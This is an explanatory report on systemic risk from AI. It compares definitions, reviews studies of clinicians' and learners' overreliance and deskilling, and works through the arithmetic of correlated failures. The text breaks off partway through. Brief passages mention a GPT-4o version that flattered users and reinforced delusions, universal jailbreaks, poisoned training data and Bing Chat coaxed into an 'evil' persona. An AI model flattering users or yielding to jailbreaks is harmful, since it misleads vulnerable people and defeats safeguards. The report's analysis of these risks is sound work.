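# Systemic risks from AI and overreliance on AI systems: what the concept covers and how funders have approached it

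## What makes a risk from AI systemic?

A risk is systemic when a failure in one place can disrupt a whole system, such as banking, health care or the electricity supply, and not only the person or firm where it began. Economists developed the idea to explain banking crises. Researchers and lawmakers now apply it to artificial intelligence, largely because so many organisations build on models from a handful of companies. They disagree about what the term covers. The European Union uses one definition to decide which AI developers carry extra legal duties, and the British government used another to decide which research projects could apply for a grant.

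### One model under many products

Many AI products are built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other people can adapt to many tasks. To make one, a developer runs an enormous collection of text, images or other data through a network of simple computing units and gradually adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the network predicts the data well. Further training then shapes how the model responds to users. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies can attempt it.

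Most other companies rent access to a model. A software firm that wants to sell hospitals a tool for summarising patients' notes does not need to train its own model. It can send each note over the internet to a model company, with instructions, and show the doctor what comes back. A bank's customer-service assistant and a school's marking aid may send their requests to the same company. The hospital, the bank and the school have no dealings with one another and may not know that they share a supplier.

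*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) examines how insurers might cover AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. It reports that three model companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of deployments. The cloud computing on which those agents run is also concentrated, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google supplying roughly 60% of it.

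### Where the term comes from

The phrase "systemic risk" became established in the financial literature in the 1980s and 1990s. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces it to studies of the bank runs of the 1930s, when the failure of local banks set off others across the financial system. The paper quotes a much-cited definition by Kaufman and Scott, which refers to "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts".

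After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the leaders of the G20 countries asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators, for a practical way to tell which institutions and markets could bring others down. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, helped prepare the response. The IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the real economy, meaning production and jobs outside finance. It proposes judging an institution's importance by its size, its links with others, and its substitutability, or whether anyone else could provide the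 same service if it failed.

In an imaginary country, twenty small banks have all lent mostly to home buyers. If house prices fall by a third, all twenty lose money in the same months, even if no bank has ever lent to another. This common exposure is why a group of small institutions can matter as much as one very large one.

Now suppose that house prices hold and only one bank is in trouble. It sells its bonds in a hurry to raise cash, which pushes down their price. Other banks that hold the same bonds have to record a loss, and when their depositors hear of it, they start to withdraw their savings. This spread of trouble from one bank to another is called contagion.

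Or suppose that every bank is healthy but the clearing house's computers break down. Payments stop across the country because the banks have no substitute for the clearing house.

When a bank weighs its risks against its profits, it has little reason to count the damage its failure would do to other banks. Economists call such damage to third parties a negative externality, and IMF, BIS and FSB staff treated it as fundamental to the concept of systemic risk. It is also the usual argument for regulation. In 2010 the G20 endorsed special treatment for what the FSB calls systemically important financial institutions, which are identified by their size, complexity and connections. The EU later singled out some AI models in a similar way, but used a very different measure.

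### Three ways for many users to fail together

People who write about AI often conflate three mechanisms that are separate in the banking example. Trout and colleagues distinguish them because insurers have to. An insurer can pay for many unrelated accidents out of the year's premiums, but it may not survive a year in which most of its customers make the same claim, a danger insurers call accumulation risk.

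One source of systemic risk is the single point of failure, a component whose loss stops everything that depends on it, like the clearing house. A region-wide outage at a large cloud provider, for example, would take many AI agents offline together. Trout and colleagues also count defects in widely used products, such as a vulnerability in Salesforce's Agentforce that affected every agent built on it and could have leaked customer data. They also include a 2025 change that made OpenAI's model GPT-4o more agreeable. OpenAI withdrew it about a week later because many people found that the model flattered users and could reinforce their delusions. This example stretches the term, because nothing had stopped working. It is clearer to keep "single point of failure" for the loss of a component, and to treat a defect in a component that goes on running as a shared cause.

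Shared causes produce correlated losses, even among users who do not depend on each other or perhaps even on the same supplier. Falling house prices caused such losses at the twenty banks. For AI, Trout and colleagues mention a court ruling that suddenly widens developers' liability, training data that an attacker has corrupted, and the universal jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses the safeguards of many different models. Researchers have demonstrated technical attacks of this kind, but none has yet caused a major loss, which Trout and colleagues attribute partly to how quickly companies patch and replace their systems.

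Failures can also arise from interaction, even when every part works as its maker intended. Trading programs that react to each other's sales can crash a market within minutes. In a minor case in early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing Chat, a chatbot that could search the web, into playing an "evil" character and posted the results online. The chatbot then used those posts as background for later conversations, which made the character easier to bring out, a loop nobody had designed. Trout and colleagues doubt that more than fifty people in the world study failures among multiple agents full time.

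The distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. A second supplier deals with an outage at the first, but it helps against a shared flaw only if its model lacks that flaw, and it may not help with problems caused by interaction. Trout and colleagues note that most application developers already keep a backup with another provider and that each provider runs several families of models, so the 80% figure overstates how much would stop working if one model failed.

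They use "systemic" only for failures of interaction, which is the narrowest usage in the field. Most other writers use the word much more broadly, so it is easy to misread here.

### Four definitions in use

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, uses the term "systemic AI safety" for research into the wider social risks of deploying AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". When AISI invited grant applications, its *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* used AI-generated misinformation to show which projects were eligible. AISI would not fund a model-focused project under this programme, such as one looking for training methods that make a model's answers more factual. It would consider a systems-focused project, which might ask how to build people's trust in legitimate digital content even while AI output remains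 unreliable. Research on cyberattacks divides in the same way: testing whether a model can help an attacker is model-focused, while studying how exposed a country's infrastructure is and how to protect it is systems-focused. Systemic overreliance is one of many possible subjects on AISI's list. The research can address almost any kind of harm, as long as it intervenes in society and its institutions.

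In their introduction, Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI. Their glossary defines them slightly differently, as risks that come from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures "rather than directly from AI capabilities". Their chapter on systemic risks covers two subjects, the labour market and human autonomy. The danger that many sectors rely on a small number of models appears in a different chapter, where it is called single points of failure and listed among the institutional obstacles to managing AI.

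The EU's AI Act, the bloc's main law on the technology, takes almost the opposite approach. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" (point 65), meaning capabilities that match or exceed those found in the most advanced models (point 64). The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model to the products that others build on it.

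Capability is hard to measure, so under *Article 51* (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). The Commission can change this threshold as technology advances. It can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

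The fourth definition uses the EU's wording more loosely. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) selected 86 documents from an initial 1,781 and sorted what they found into 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk. They adopt Article 3(65) but interpret it to mean large-scale risks to society, which they acknowledge departs from the financial sense of "systemic risk". Their interpretation largely omits the link to high-impact capabilities.

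### Two test cases

A modest language model could be trained with 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the EU threshold, and be cheap enough that thousands of employers use products built on it to sort job applications. If it marked down anyone with a career gap, the same applicants would lose out everywhere they applied. A second model could be trained with 10^26 operations and be among the most capable in the world, but its developer might sell it only to forty research laboratories.

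| Definition | Weak model, many users, shared bias | Powerful model, few users |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, BIS and FSB, by analogy | Only if hiring itself stops working properly | No, unless much else depends on those laboratories |
| AI Security Institute | Yes | Mostly a matter for tests of the model |
| Bengio and colleagues | Yes by the glossary, doubtful by the introduction | No, since deployment is not widespread |
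| EU AI Act | Not presumed, though the Commission could try to designate it | Presumed |
| Uuk and colleagues | Yes, as large-scale discrimination | Yes, if it could cause harm on a large scale |

The EU's answers differ from the others, and they are less simple than they look in the table. The European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, gives significant impact through reach as a ground for classifying a model, and lists the number of business and private users among the factors the Commission should weigh. The hiring model could therefore be included. Its developer could reasonably reply that Article 3(65) concerns risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and that a prejudice against career gaps is not such a risk. If the tool were built only to sort applications, it would not be a general-purpose model, and this part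 of the Act would not apply to it. The second model's developer may challenge the presumption by arguing that the model's particular characteristics make it safe to leave out.

Hacker and colleagues regard this as a basic mistake. They argue that a threshold based on computing power can miss small systems embedded deep in critical infrastructure and catch large ones that hardly anyone has built into anything. In finance, decades of research had taught regulators to look at how the parts of the system interact. Hacker and colleagues think the EU did better in its earlier Digital Services Act, which places duties concerning systemic risk on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

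The threshold still has some merit. A developer can estimate training operations before release, when nobody knows how many users a model will have. Some of the dangers that worried the lawmakers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, also require only one user. The Act measures how much harm a model could do, while a financial regulator would want to know how much else would fail if the model failed. Both are reasonable concerns, but using "systemic risk" for both hides the difference between them.

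### Does the term cover everything?

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls systemic risk a catch-all and argues that in the AI Act it stands in for uncertainty about what AI models will do. In finance, Carey writes, the term refers to failures that start inside a well-documented system and spread through it. The AI Act also applies it to any effect a model might have on society, from damage to democracy to deeper inequality, and leaves much of the work of specifying the risks to the companies it regulates.

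The taxonomy of Uuk and colleagues looks like strong evidence for this charge, but some of its breadth comes from the method. Its 13 categories run from discrimination and environmental damage to nuclear weapons, and one of them, harms to non-humans, includes the development of AI capable of suffering. The team searched for "societal impact", "existential risk" and "large-scale harm" as well as "systemic risk", and set out to record what academics had written without judging whether it was plausible.

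Others have tried to narrow the term. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, exclude the electricity and water that AI consumes directly and count only harms that follow from AI's integration into the economy and society, such as the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of something. They only partly succeed in narrowing it, since their list of impacts still extends to the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge.

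Hacker and colleagues give a fuller answer, drawing four criteria from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems: the scale of the damage, harm to the group that exceeds the sum of harms to individuals, possible irreversibility, and complexity that lets failures cascade in ways that are hard to predict. These criteria are useful, but scale and irreversibility exclude little, since many social changes are large and hard to reverse. The cascade criterion excludes much more, because anyone who invokes it has to describe how the failure spreads.

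In a footnote to their definition of systemic risk, IMF, BIS and FSB staff considered a collapse in an asset's price that makes many people poorer and damages the economy. They counted it as a systemic event only if it disrupted a financial service, for example by weakening banks so much that they cut their lending. By this standard, calling even a severe risk systemic requires identifying the system, the service it provides and how the failure impairs that service.

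That test applies fairly easily to AI. A wave of job losses would be a serious social problem, but it would count as systemic only if it stopped an essential service from working. A fault in a model that half a country's hospitals used to prioritise patients would count immediately. The test excludes much of what Bengio and colleagues discuss under "systemic risks", but that doesn't make those risks less important.

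The test will never be exact either, and Carey's contrast with finance overstates how precise finance is. The same staff reported in 2009, at the end of the worst banking crisis in decades, that most G20 members had no formal definition of systemic importance. They expected assessments to rest on judgement and to be a matter of degree. Some of the vagueness was deliberate, since the staff warned that overly specific criteria would encourage firms to game them.

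From here on, this report uses "systemic risk" in a narrower sense, to mean the risk that a failure disrupts a whole system, such as finance or health care, and not only the party where it began. It considers failures that arise when many parties depend on the same or similar AI models, or when AI systems interact. "Systemic AI safety" keeps AISI's broader meaning, and the Act's definition of systemic risk applies in discussions of EU law.

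## How does systemic overreliance differ from one person relying too much on AI?

Reliance on an AI system means acting on its output or organizing work to depend on the system. An individual relies on a system appropriately when they follow its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Accepting too much of its advice is overreliance, and rejecting advice that would have helped is underreliance.

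### Measuring reliance in one person

To measure this, researchers record a person's answer before and after the AI's advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use a method that looks only at cases where the advice could make a difference. It produces two rates:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
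- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

A perfect user would score 100% on both measures. Someone who always followed the AI's advice would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never followed it would score the reverse.

In the experiment, 46 doctors in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer of an AI assistant that searches medical texts and cites what it finds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They took the AI's correct advice in 110 of the 171 cases where their own answer was wrong, and kept their own correct answer in 31 of the 48 cases where the AI's advice was wrong, a rate of about 64% for both. Doctors kept their correct answer much less often when they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong one (8 of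 23 cases) than when they thought no source did (23 of 25). These numbers are small, and doctors who were already half convinced by the AI's answer may have been more inclined to think the sources supported it.

Both rates depend on hindsight. A pharmacist who follows a system that is right 999 times in 1,000 will occasionally make a mistake by following it, and it would be odd to call that careless. It is fairer to judge the pharmacist's habit than a single case, and to call the habit overreliance only if it goes beyond what the system's reliability, or the available fallback, justifies.

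Automation bias is one cause of overreliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues describes it as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It can lead people to accept a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Laziness seems to contribute, as well as trust. In an experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when corrections took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI.

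### What makes overreliance systemic

The AI Security Institute describes two forms of systemic overreliance. In one, many users or infrastructure companies rely on AI excessively and act on incorrect outputs. In the other, these users or companies are unprepared for AI systems suddenly becoming unavailable. The second form can occur even if the AI makes no mistakes. For example, an electricity company whose model has never been wrong still relies on it too much if nobody on the night shift can balance the grid without it.

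The AI Security Institute (AISI) leaves open how much reliance is too much, and asked grant applicants to work out an acceptable level based on how critical the task is and how easily users could replace the model. *Navigating the uncharted*, AISI's later outline of its research priorities, changes the term to "critical overreliance" and gives energy grids, supply chains and telecommunications networks as examples.

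The first form, taken literally, covers any large number of people who make mistakes with AI, even if the mistakes are unrelated. Mistakes usually disrupt a whole system, such as a country's hospitals, only when many people rely on AI, they receive the same error and act on it at about the same time, and nothing else catches the error or makes up for the damage. In an outage, people lose a shared supplier instead of receiving the same error.

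A doctor might ask an AI system for the dose of a blood thinner, receive a figure ten times too high and prescribe it. If the patient bleeds and needs emergency treatment, the doctor's overreliance has done grave harm, but the hospital can cope and the next patient receives normal care.

Over the following year, 500 doctors around the country accept wrong doses from AI systems, and every mistake is different. Some doses are too high and others too low, and they involve dozens of drugs. AISI's wording covers this case, since many users are acting on incorrect outputs. The total harm may be terrible, but the patients arrive at different hospitals on different days with different problems, and hospitals already deal with scattered medication errors.

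If all 500 doctors instead prescribe the same tenfold dose of the same blood thinner in one week, the number of patients is no higher than before, but they all need the same antidote, donated blood and intensive care beds. Once these run out, people who never took the drug suffer too, because hospitals can no longer treat them properly. Only this third case is clearly systemic as financial regulators use the word. If the same 500 overdoses were spread over ten years, there would be about one a week, and supplies would probably last. And if pharmacists checked every prescription against an independent table of doses, they would stop most of the errors from reaching patients, even if the doctors relied on the AI just as heavily.

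Shared errors are, however, easier to find than unrelated ones. Somebody would notice hundreds of identical overdoses in a week, and a single correction to the model could stop them. Unrelated mistakes can continue for years without forming a pattern. The most troublesome shared error might therefore be a subtle one, such as an antibiotic dose slightly too low to work reliably, which could do a great deal of harm before anyone connected the cases. The next section explains how much a shared model raises the probability of many simultaneous errors.

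### When every user is being sensible

Systemic overreliance can occur even when no one is careless. Suppose forty hospitals use the same AI service to read scans because it reads them better and faster than their own staff. Each plans to hire ten temporary radiologists from the same agency if the service fails. The agency has thirty, which is enough for any one hospital but not for the four hundred that all forty would need if the service failed everywhere.

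Suppose each of *n* hospitals needs *r* people in an emergency and the agency has *R*. A single hospital is safe when *r* is no greater than *R*, but the group is safe only when *n* × *r* is no greater than *R*. A hospital's manager has good reason to check the first condition but may be unable to check the second, which requires knowing what the other hospitals have planned. Each user's reliance can therefore stay within the fallback available to that user while their combined reliance far exceeds the fallback available to all of them.

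Second opinions can fail in a similar way. A second doctor may notice what the first one missed, but if both consult the same model, the second may repeat the first one's mistake. Even if each doctor diagnoses more accurately than before and patients are better off on average, patients have lost a safeguard that neither doctor was responsible for maintaining.

The same problem can develop more slowly through training. A hospital can save money by giving AI the routine scans that junior doctors used to practise on, and later hire experienced doctors from hospitals that still train them. This works well for the first few hospitals, but if most do it, there will eventually be too few experienced doctors to hire.

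In each example, part of the harm from one user's reliance falls on other people, the same negative externality as in banking. Advising individuals to use AI carefully won't solve this, because they are already making reasonable choices. How much this matters in practice depends partly on how people behave with AI, which experiments have begun to measure.

### Following bad advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations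 for three cases.

Reviewers then marked each doctor's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which advice the doctor had received. Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), so the course had not fully protected the doctors from flawed advice.

The trial is limited evidence of harm because no group worked without AI. Some of the gap may come from good advice helping one group, while doctors in the other recognised the bad advice, ignored it and did as well as they would have alone. A hospital also wouldn't keep a tool that is wrong in half of all cases. The result gives reason to expect that many doctors across the profession would miss a model's error even after training, but it can't show how often a real model would give them all the same error,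 or how many of the resulting mistakes a nurse, pharmacist or laboratory test would catch. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, warnings about the model's accuracy reduced the bias, raising scores by 7.6 points.

Rates in other experiments look very different, partly because researchers count them differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, first alone and then with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong judgement after good advice in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful reversals more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

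The 7% in the pathology study is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared directly with the 35% from Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study. In that study, doctors gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it. As a share of all 736 assessments, those 17 cases would be about 2%. The 35% is more relevant for estimating what would happen if a widely used model went wrong, because it describes how doctors behave when the AI gives them a wrong answer.

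### Losing a skill

The second form of systemic overreliance, being unprepared for AI's absence, depends on what people can still do unaided. Researchers call it deskilling when people lose a skill because they leave it to a machine. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of the doctors' skill is the adenoma detection rate, the proportion of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

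Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection aid in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the aid was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

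Something other than AI may explain the fall, because the study compared two different periods. The patients differed somewhat, although the team adjusted for age and sex. The centres were also much busier in the second period. They carried out 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and freed up capacity for other patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, notes that the study doesn't report withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. If busier doctors looked more quickly, they could have missed more adenomas without losing any skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, arguably the more important figure, hardly changed.

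A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after its removal. The trial used a slightly different measure, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after removal, which was not statistically significantly different from the share before AI.

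Yuichi Mori, a gastroenterologist, worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work declined, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Deskilling might then wear off after doctors stop using AI. A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. Okumura and colleagues observed doctors who alternated between examinations with and without AI, much as the Polish doctors did. Their *Reply to Henry and East* reports that detection held up "without evidence of deskilling". However, that study ran for three years, long enough that gains from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

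Even a temporary effect would matter in an outage, because everyone would be in their first days without the tool. But the evidence for any effect is weak. Replying to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues described it as a way of generating hypotheses. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the study more optimistically. They distinguish automation bias, an immediate failure of judgement, from "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably and attend to something else. A doctor who no longer scans every frame for polyps may use the effort to examine the bowel more completely. They think this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is absent or wrong.

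The Polish and Norwegian studies cover 32 doctors, one procedure and two AI products, so they are weak evidence about medicine as a whole. Most colonoscopies can also wait until a failed system is working again, which limits the harm from an outage. A decline in unaided skill becomes a systemic danger when it affects most of the people who would have to take over urgent work. The decline wouldn't start a crisis, but it would make hospitals less able to cope with one.

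### Not learning it in the first place

People now entering a profession may not get the years of practice that experienced staff had before AI arrived. The experimental evidence is somewhat stronger here, though it covers very short periods.

In 2025, Bastani and colleagues published a trial in which nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Pupils with an ordinary chat interface did 48% better in practice than those with only their books and notes, but 17% worse in the exam that followed, which they took without AI. A third group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and held back the answers. These pupils did 127% better in practice, and about as well in the exam as pupils who had practised without AI. The harm therefore came from how the AI was provided, and a fairly simple redesign largely removed it. The trial covered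 a few sessions in one subject, and teenagers preparing for an exam have different incentives from adults whose jobs depend on what they know.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 adult programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for the Python programming language that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. All then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code), a skill people need to check an AI's work. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

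Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who handed over all the coding averaged 39%, while seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. Participants chose their own approach, so the second group may simply have been keener to learn. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic calls them "mostly junior". This makes the result more worrying in one respect, because experience did not prevent people from learning less about an unfamiliar tool.

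A later experiment had a similar result. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a simple web game. Some worked with an AI agent that edited their code directly, and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent's users produced more accurate programs but understood them much less well. When everyone had to add new features without the agent, its users did slightly better because they started from better code. After the researchers adjusted for that head start, the agent's users did worse. The study compared two kinds of AI assistance and did not test students working without AI.

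Both programming studies tested participants within hours, and nobody has shown that the same people would know less after a year on the job. They might pick up the missing knowledge the first time something broke, or they might never need it, just as most programmers today never need to know how a processor adds two numbers. The risk for a profession is that it will still need some people who can find faults in AI-written code, but ordinary work will no longer train them. Finding out whether this happens would take years of records on how new recruits perform, with and without AI, across many employers.

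### Emotional dependence

People can also come to depend on AI for company or comfort. AISI treats emotional dependence as a research priority separate from critical overreliance, and is especially concerned about young and vulnerable people. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a survey of about 2,000 people in the UK. A third had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the previous year, 8% did so weekly, and 4% daily.

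Emotional attachment to chatbots mainly harms individuals, however common it becomes. One person's attachment doesn't usually make another's worse, and essential services keep running if a companion app stops working. The flattering version of GPT-4o is a borderline case because it reached many vulnerable users at once. The damage was still the sum of the harm to each user, but it would have been systemic if enough people had needed help at the same time to overwhelm mental health services.

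### The cost of relying too little

AISI also lists systemic underreliance as a possible problem but doesn't define it. One reason to take it seriously is how much harm occurs without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States each year. It also describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method of two readers, and the reading workload fell by 44%. A country that refused this tool would find roughly 140 fewer cancers at screening for every 100,000 women and pay for many more hours of radiologists' time. The trial didn't measure deaths, so it doesn't show how many more women would die as a result.

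Doctors may also fail to use good advice from AI. Sánchez describes an American trial in which doctors scored 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some doctors may have dismissed correct answers, and others may have asked poor questions. In a newer randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, reported in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors using AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

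In the dermatology experiment, doctors abandoned a correct answer for bad advice 17 times and failed to take good advice that would have corrected them 61 times. Each error occurred in about 35% of the cases where it was possible, but the AI was right far more often than it was wrong, so excessive caution led to more wrong answers than excessive trust did. This imbalance should grow as models improve, and a campaign that made doctors more suspicious of AI in general could easily do more harm than good.

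This is a strong argument against telling people to use AI less. It has limits even for the average patient, since detecting more is not always better. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that using AI in colonoscopies leads doctors to remove 11% to 39% more growths that were never going to become cancer. The argument is weaker still as an answer to concerns about systemic overreliance, because such trials measure what happens on ordinary days, when the system is running and its errors are scattered.

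Suppose that AI saves 200 lives a year across a country's hospitals, but that once every twenty years it fails in all of them together and 1,000 people die. The failures kill an average of 50 people a year, so AI still saves 150 lives a year on balance. Now suppose that the hospitals could limit the deaths in each failure to 200 by keeping enough trained staff and spare equipment, and that the money for this would otherwise have saved 10 lives a year. The net gain would rise to 180 lives a year. The hospitals would use AI as much as before, but they would no longer overrely on it, because they would have the means to cope without it. But each hospital's reserve would also help its neighbours in an emergency, so each has a reason to leave the expense to the others.

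## Why does sharing a model turn separate mistakes into one large failure?

Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing in any given week. On average, one hospital a week has a failure, whether the hospitals use 100 different systems or all use the same one. If the systems are unrelated, most weeks have two failures or fewer. If the hospitals share a system that fails either everywhere or nowhere, they typically go many months without a failure, and then all 100 have one in the same week.

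### The arithmetic

If each of *N* hospitals has a chance *p* of failing, the expected number of failures is *Np*, because averages add up regardless of how the failures are related.

The spread around that average does depend on how the hospitals' failures are related. Statisticians measure it by the variance, the average squared distance from the expected number, or by its square root, the standard deviation. Each hospital adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and each pair that tends to fail together adds more. The pair's covariance is the probability that both fail minus *p*², the probability that both would fail if their failures were independent. Dividing the covariance by *p*(1 − *p*) gives the correlation *r*, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for hospitals that always fail together.

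There are *N* hospitals and, counting each pair in both orders, *N*(*N* − 1) pairs. Adding everything up gives:

variance = *Np*(1 − *p*) + *N*(*N* − 1)*rp*(1 − *p*) = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori (2008), in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, give the same formula and note that toxicologists, storage engineers and lenders all need models of this kind. For the 100 hospitals, it produces these results:

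| | Expected failures | Standard deviation | If one hospital fails, chance that another does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (*r* = 0) | 1 | 1.0 | 1% |
| Weakly related (*r* = 0.1) | 1 | 3.3 | 11% |
| One shared fate (*r* = 1) | 1 | 10 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.1 sounds harmless, but the formula multiplies it by 99, because every hospital has 99 others to fail with.

Adding more hospitals doesn't solve the problem. *Asset correlation estimation for inhomogeneous exposure pools* (2017), which is about credit defaults, splits the variance of the failure rate into a part that shrinks as the pool grows and a part that does not. If failures are independent, going from 100 hospitals to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation of the failure rate from 1% to 0.1%. If *r* is 0.1, it only falls from 3.3% to 3.1%.

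### A better model with a worse worst case

Now a company offers the hospitals a shared model with a 0.5% chance of failing in any week. Each hospital's manager compares 0.5% with 1% and buys it. The average number of failures halves, to one every two weeks.

But if the shared model fails everywhere at once, all 100 hospitals fail together in one week out of 200, or about once every four years. With independent systems, the chance of all 100 failing in a given week was 1 in 10^200. Even ten failures in the same week would have happened only about once in 250,000 years.

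Whether sharing a model is the worse choice depends on how the damage grows with the number of failures. If each failure costs £1 million regardless of other failures, the shared model is better because it halves the average cost. Its advantage can be even larger if most of the cost comes from investigating what went wrong. Assuming one investigation for each week with any failures, independent systems need one in 63% of weeks and the shared model in only 0.5%.

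A society should worry about simultaneous failures when damage grows faster than the number of failures. If damage grows with the square of that number, ten simultaneous failures do 100 times as much damage as one, and 100 do 10,000 times as much. The independent systems would then cause an average of about 2 units of damage a week, while the shared model would cause 50, even though it fails half as often. The shared model would have to be about fifty times as reliable as the independent systems to do no more damage than they do.

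Squaring is an arbitrary choice, but damage often grows steeply when the hospitals still working have to take patients from those that failed. Say each working hospital can take 10% more patients than usual. If nine of the 100 hospitals fail, the other 91 can absorb their patients. If ten fail, the remaining 90 have room for only nine hospitals' worth, and some patients go untreated. Ten hospitals almost never fail at once when their systems are independent, but with a shared model they all fail together about every four years, leaving nowhere to send patients. The independent systems therefore leave far fewer people without care, even though they have twice as many failures.

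Real cases are less extreme. Hospitals that share a model use it on different patients, and staff catch some of its errors, so the hospitals' failures are rarely perfectly correlated, though a complete outage comes close. Separate systems are not fully independent either, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes, as the next section shows.

### Why the correlation is not enough

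The correlation describes pairs of hospitals, but the worst case depends on what happens to all of them together. Two quite different patterns of failure can have the same *p* of 1% and the same *r* of 0.1:

- In about one week in 1,000, all 100 hospitals fail. In every other week, each has an independent 0.9% chance of failing.
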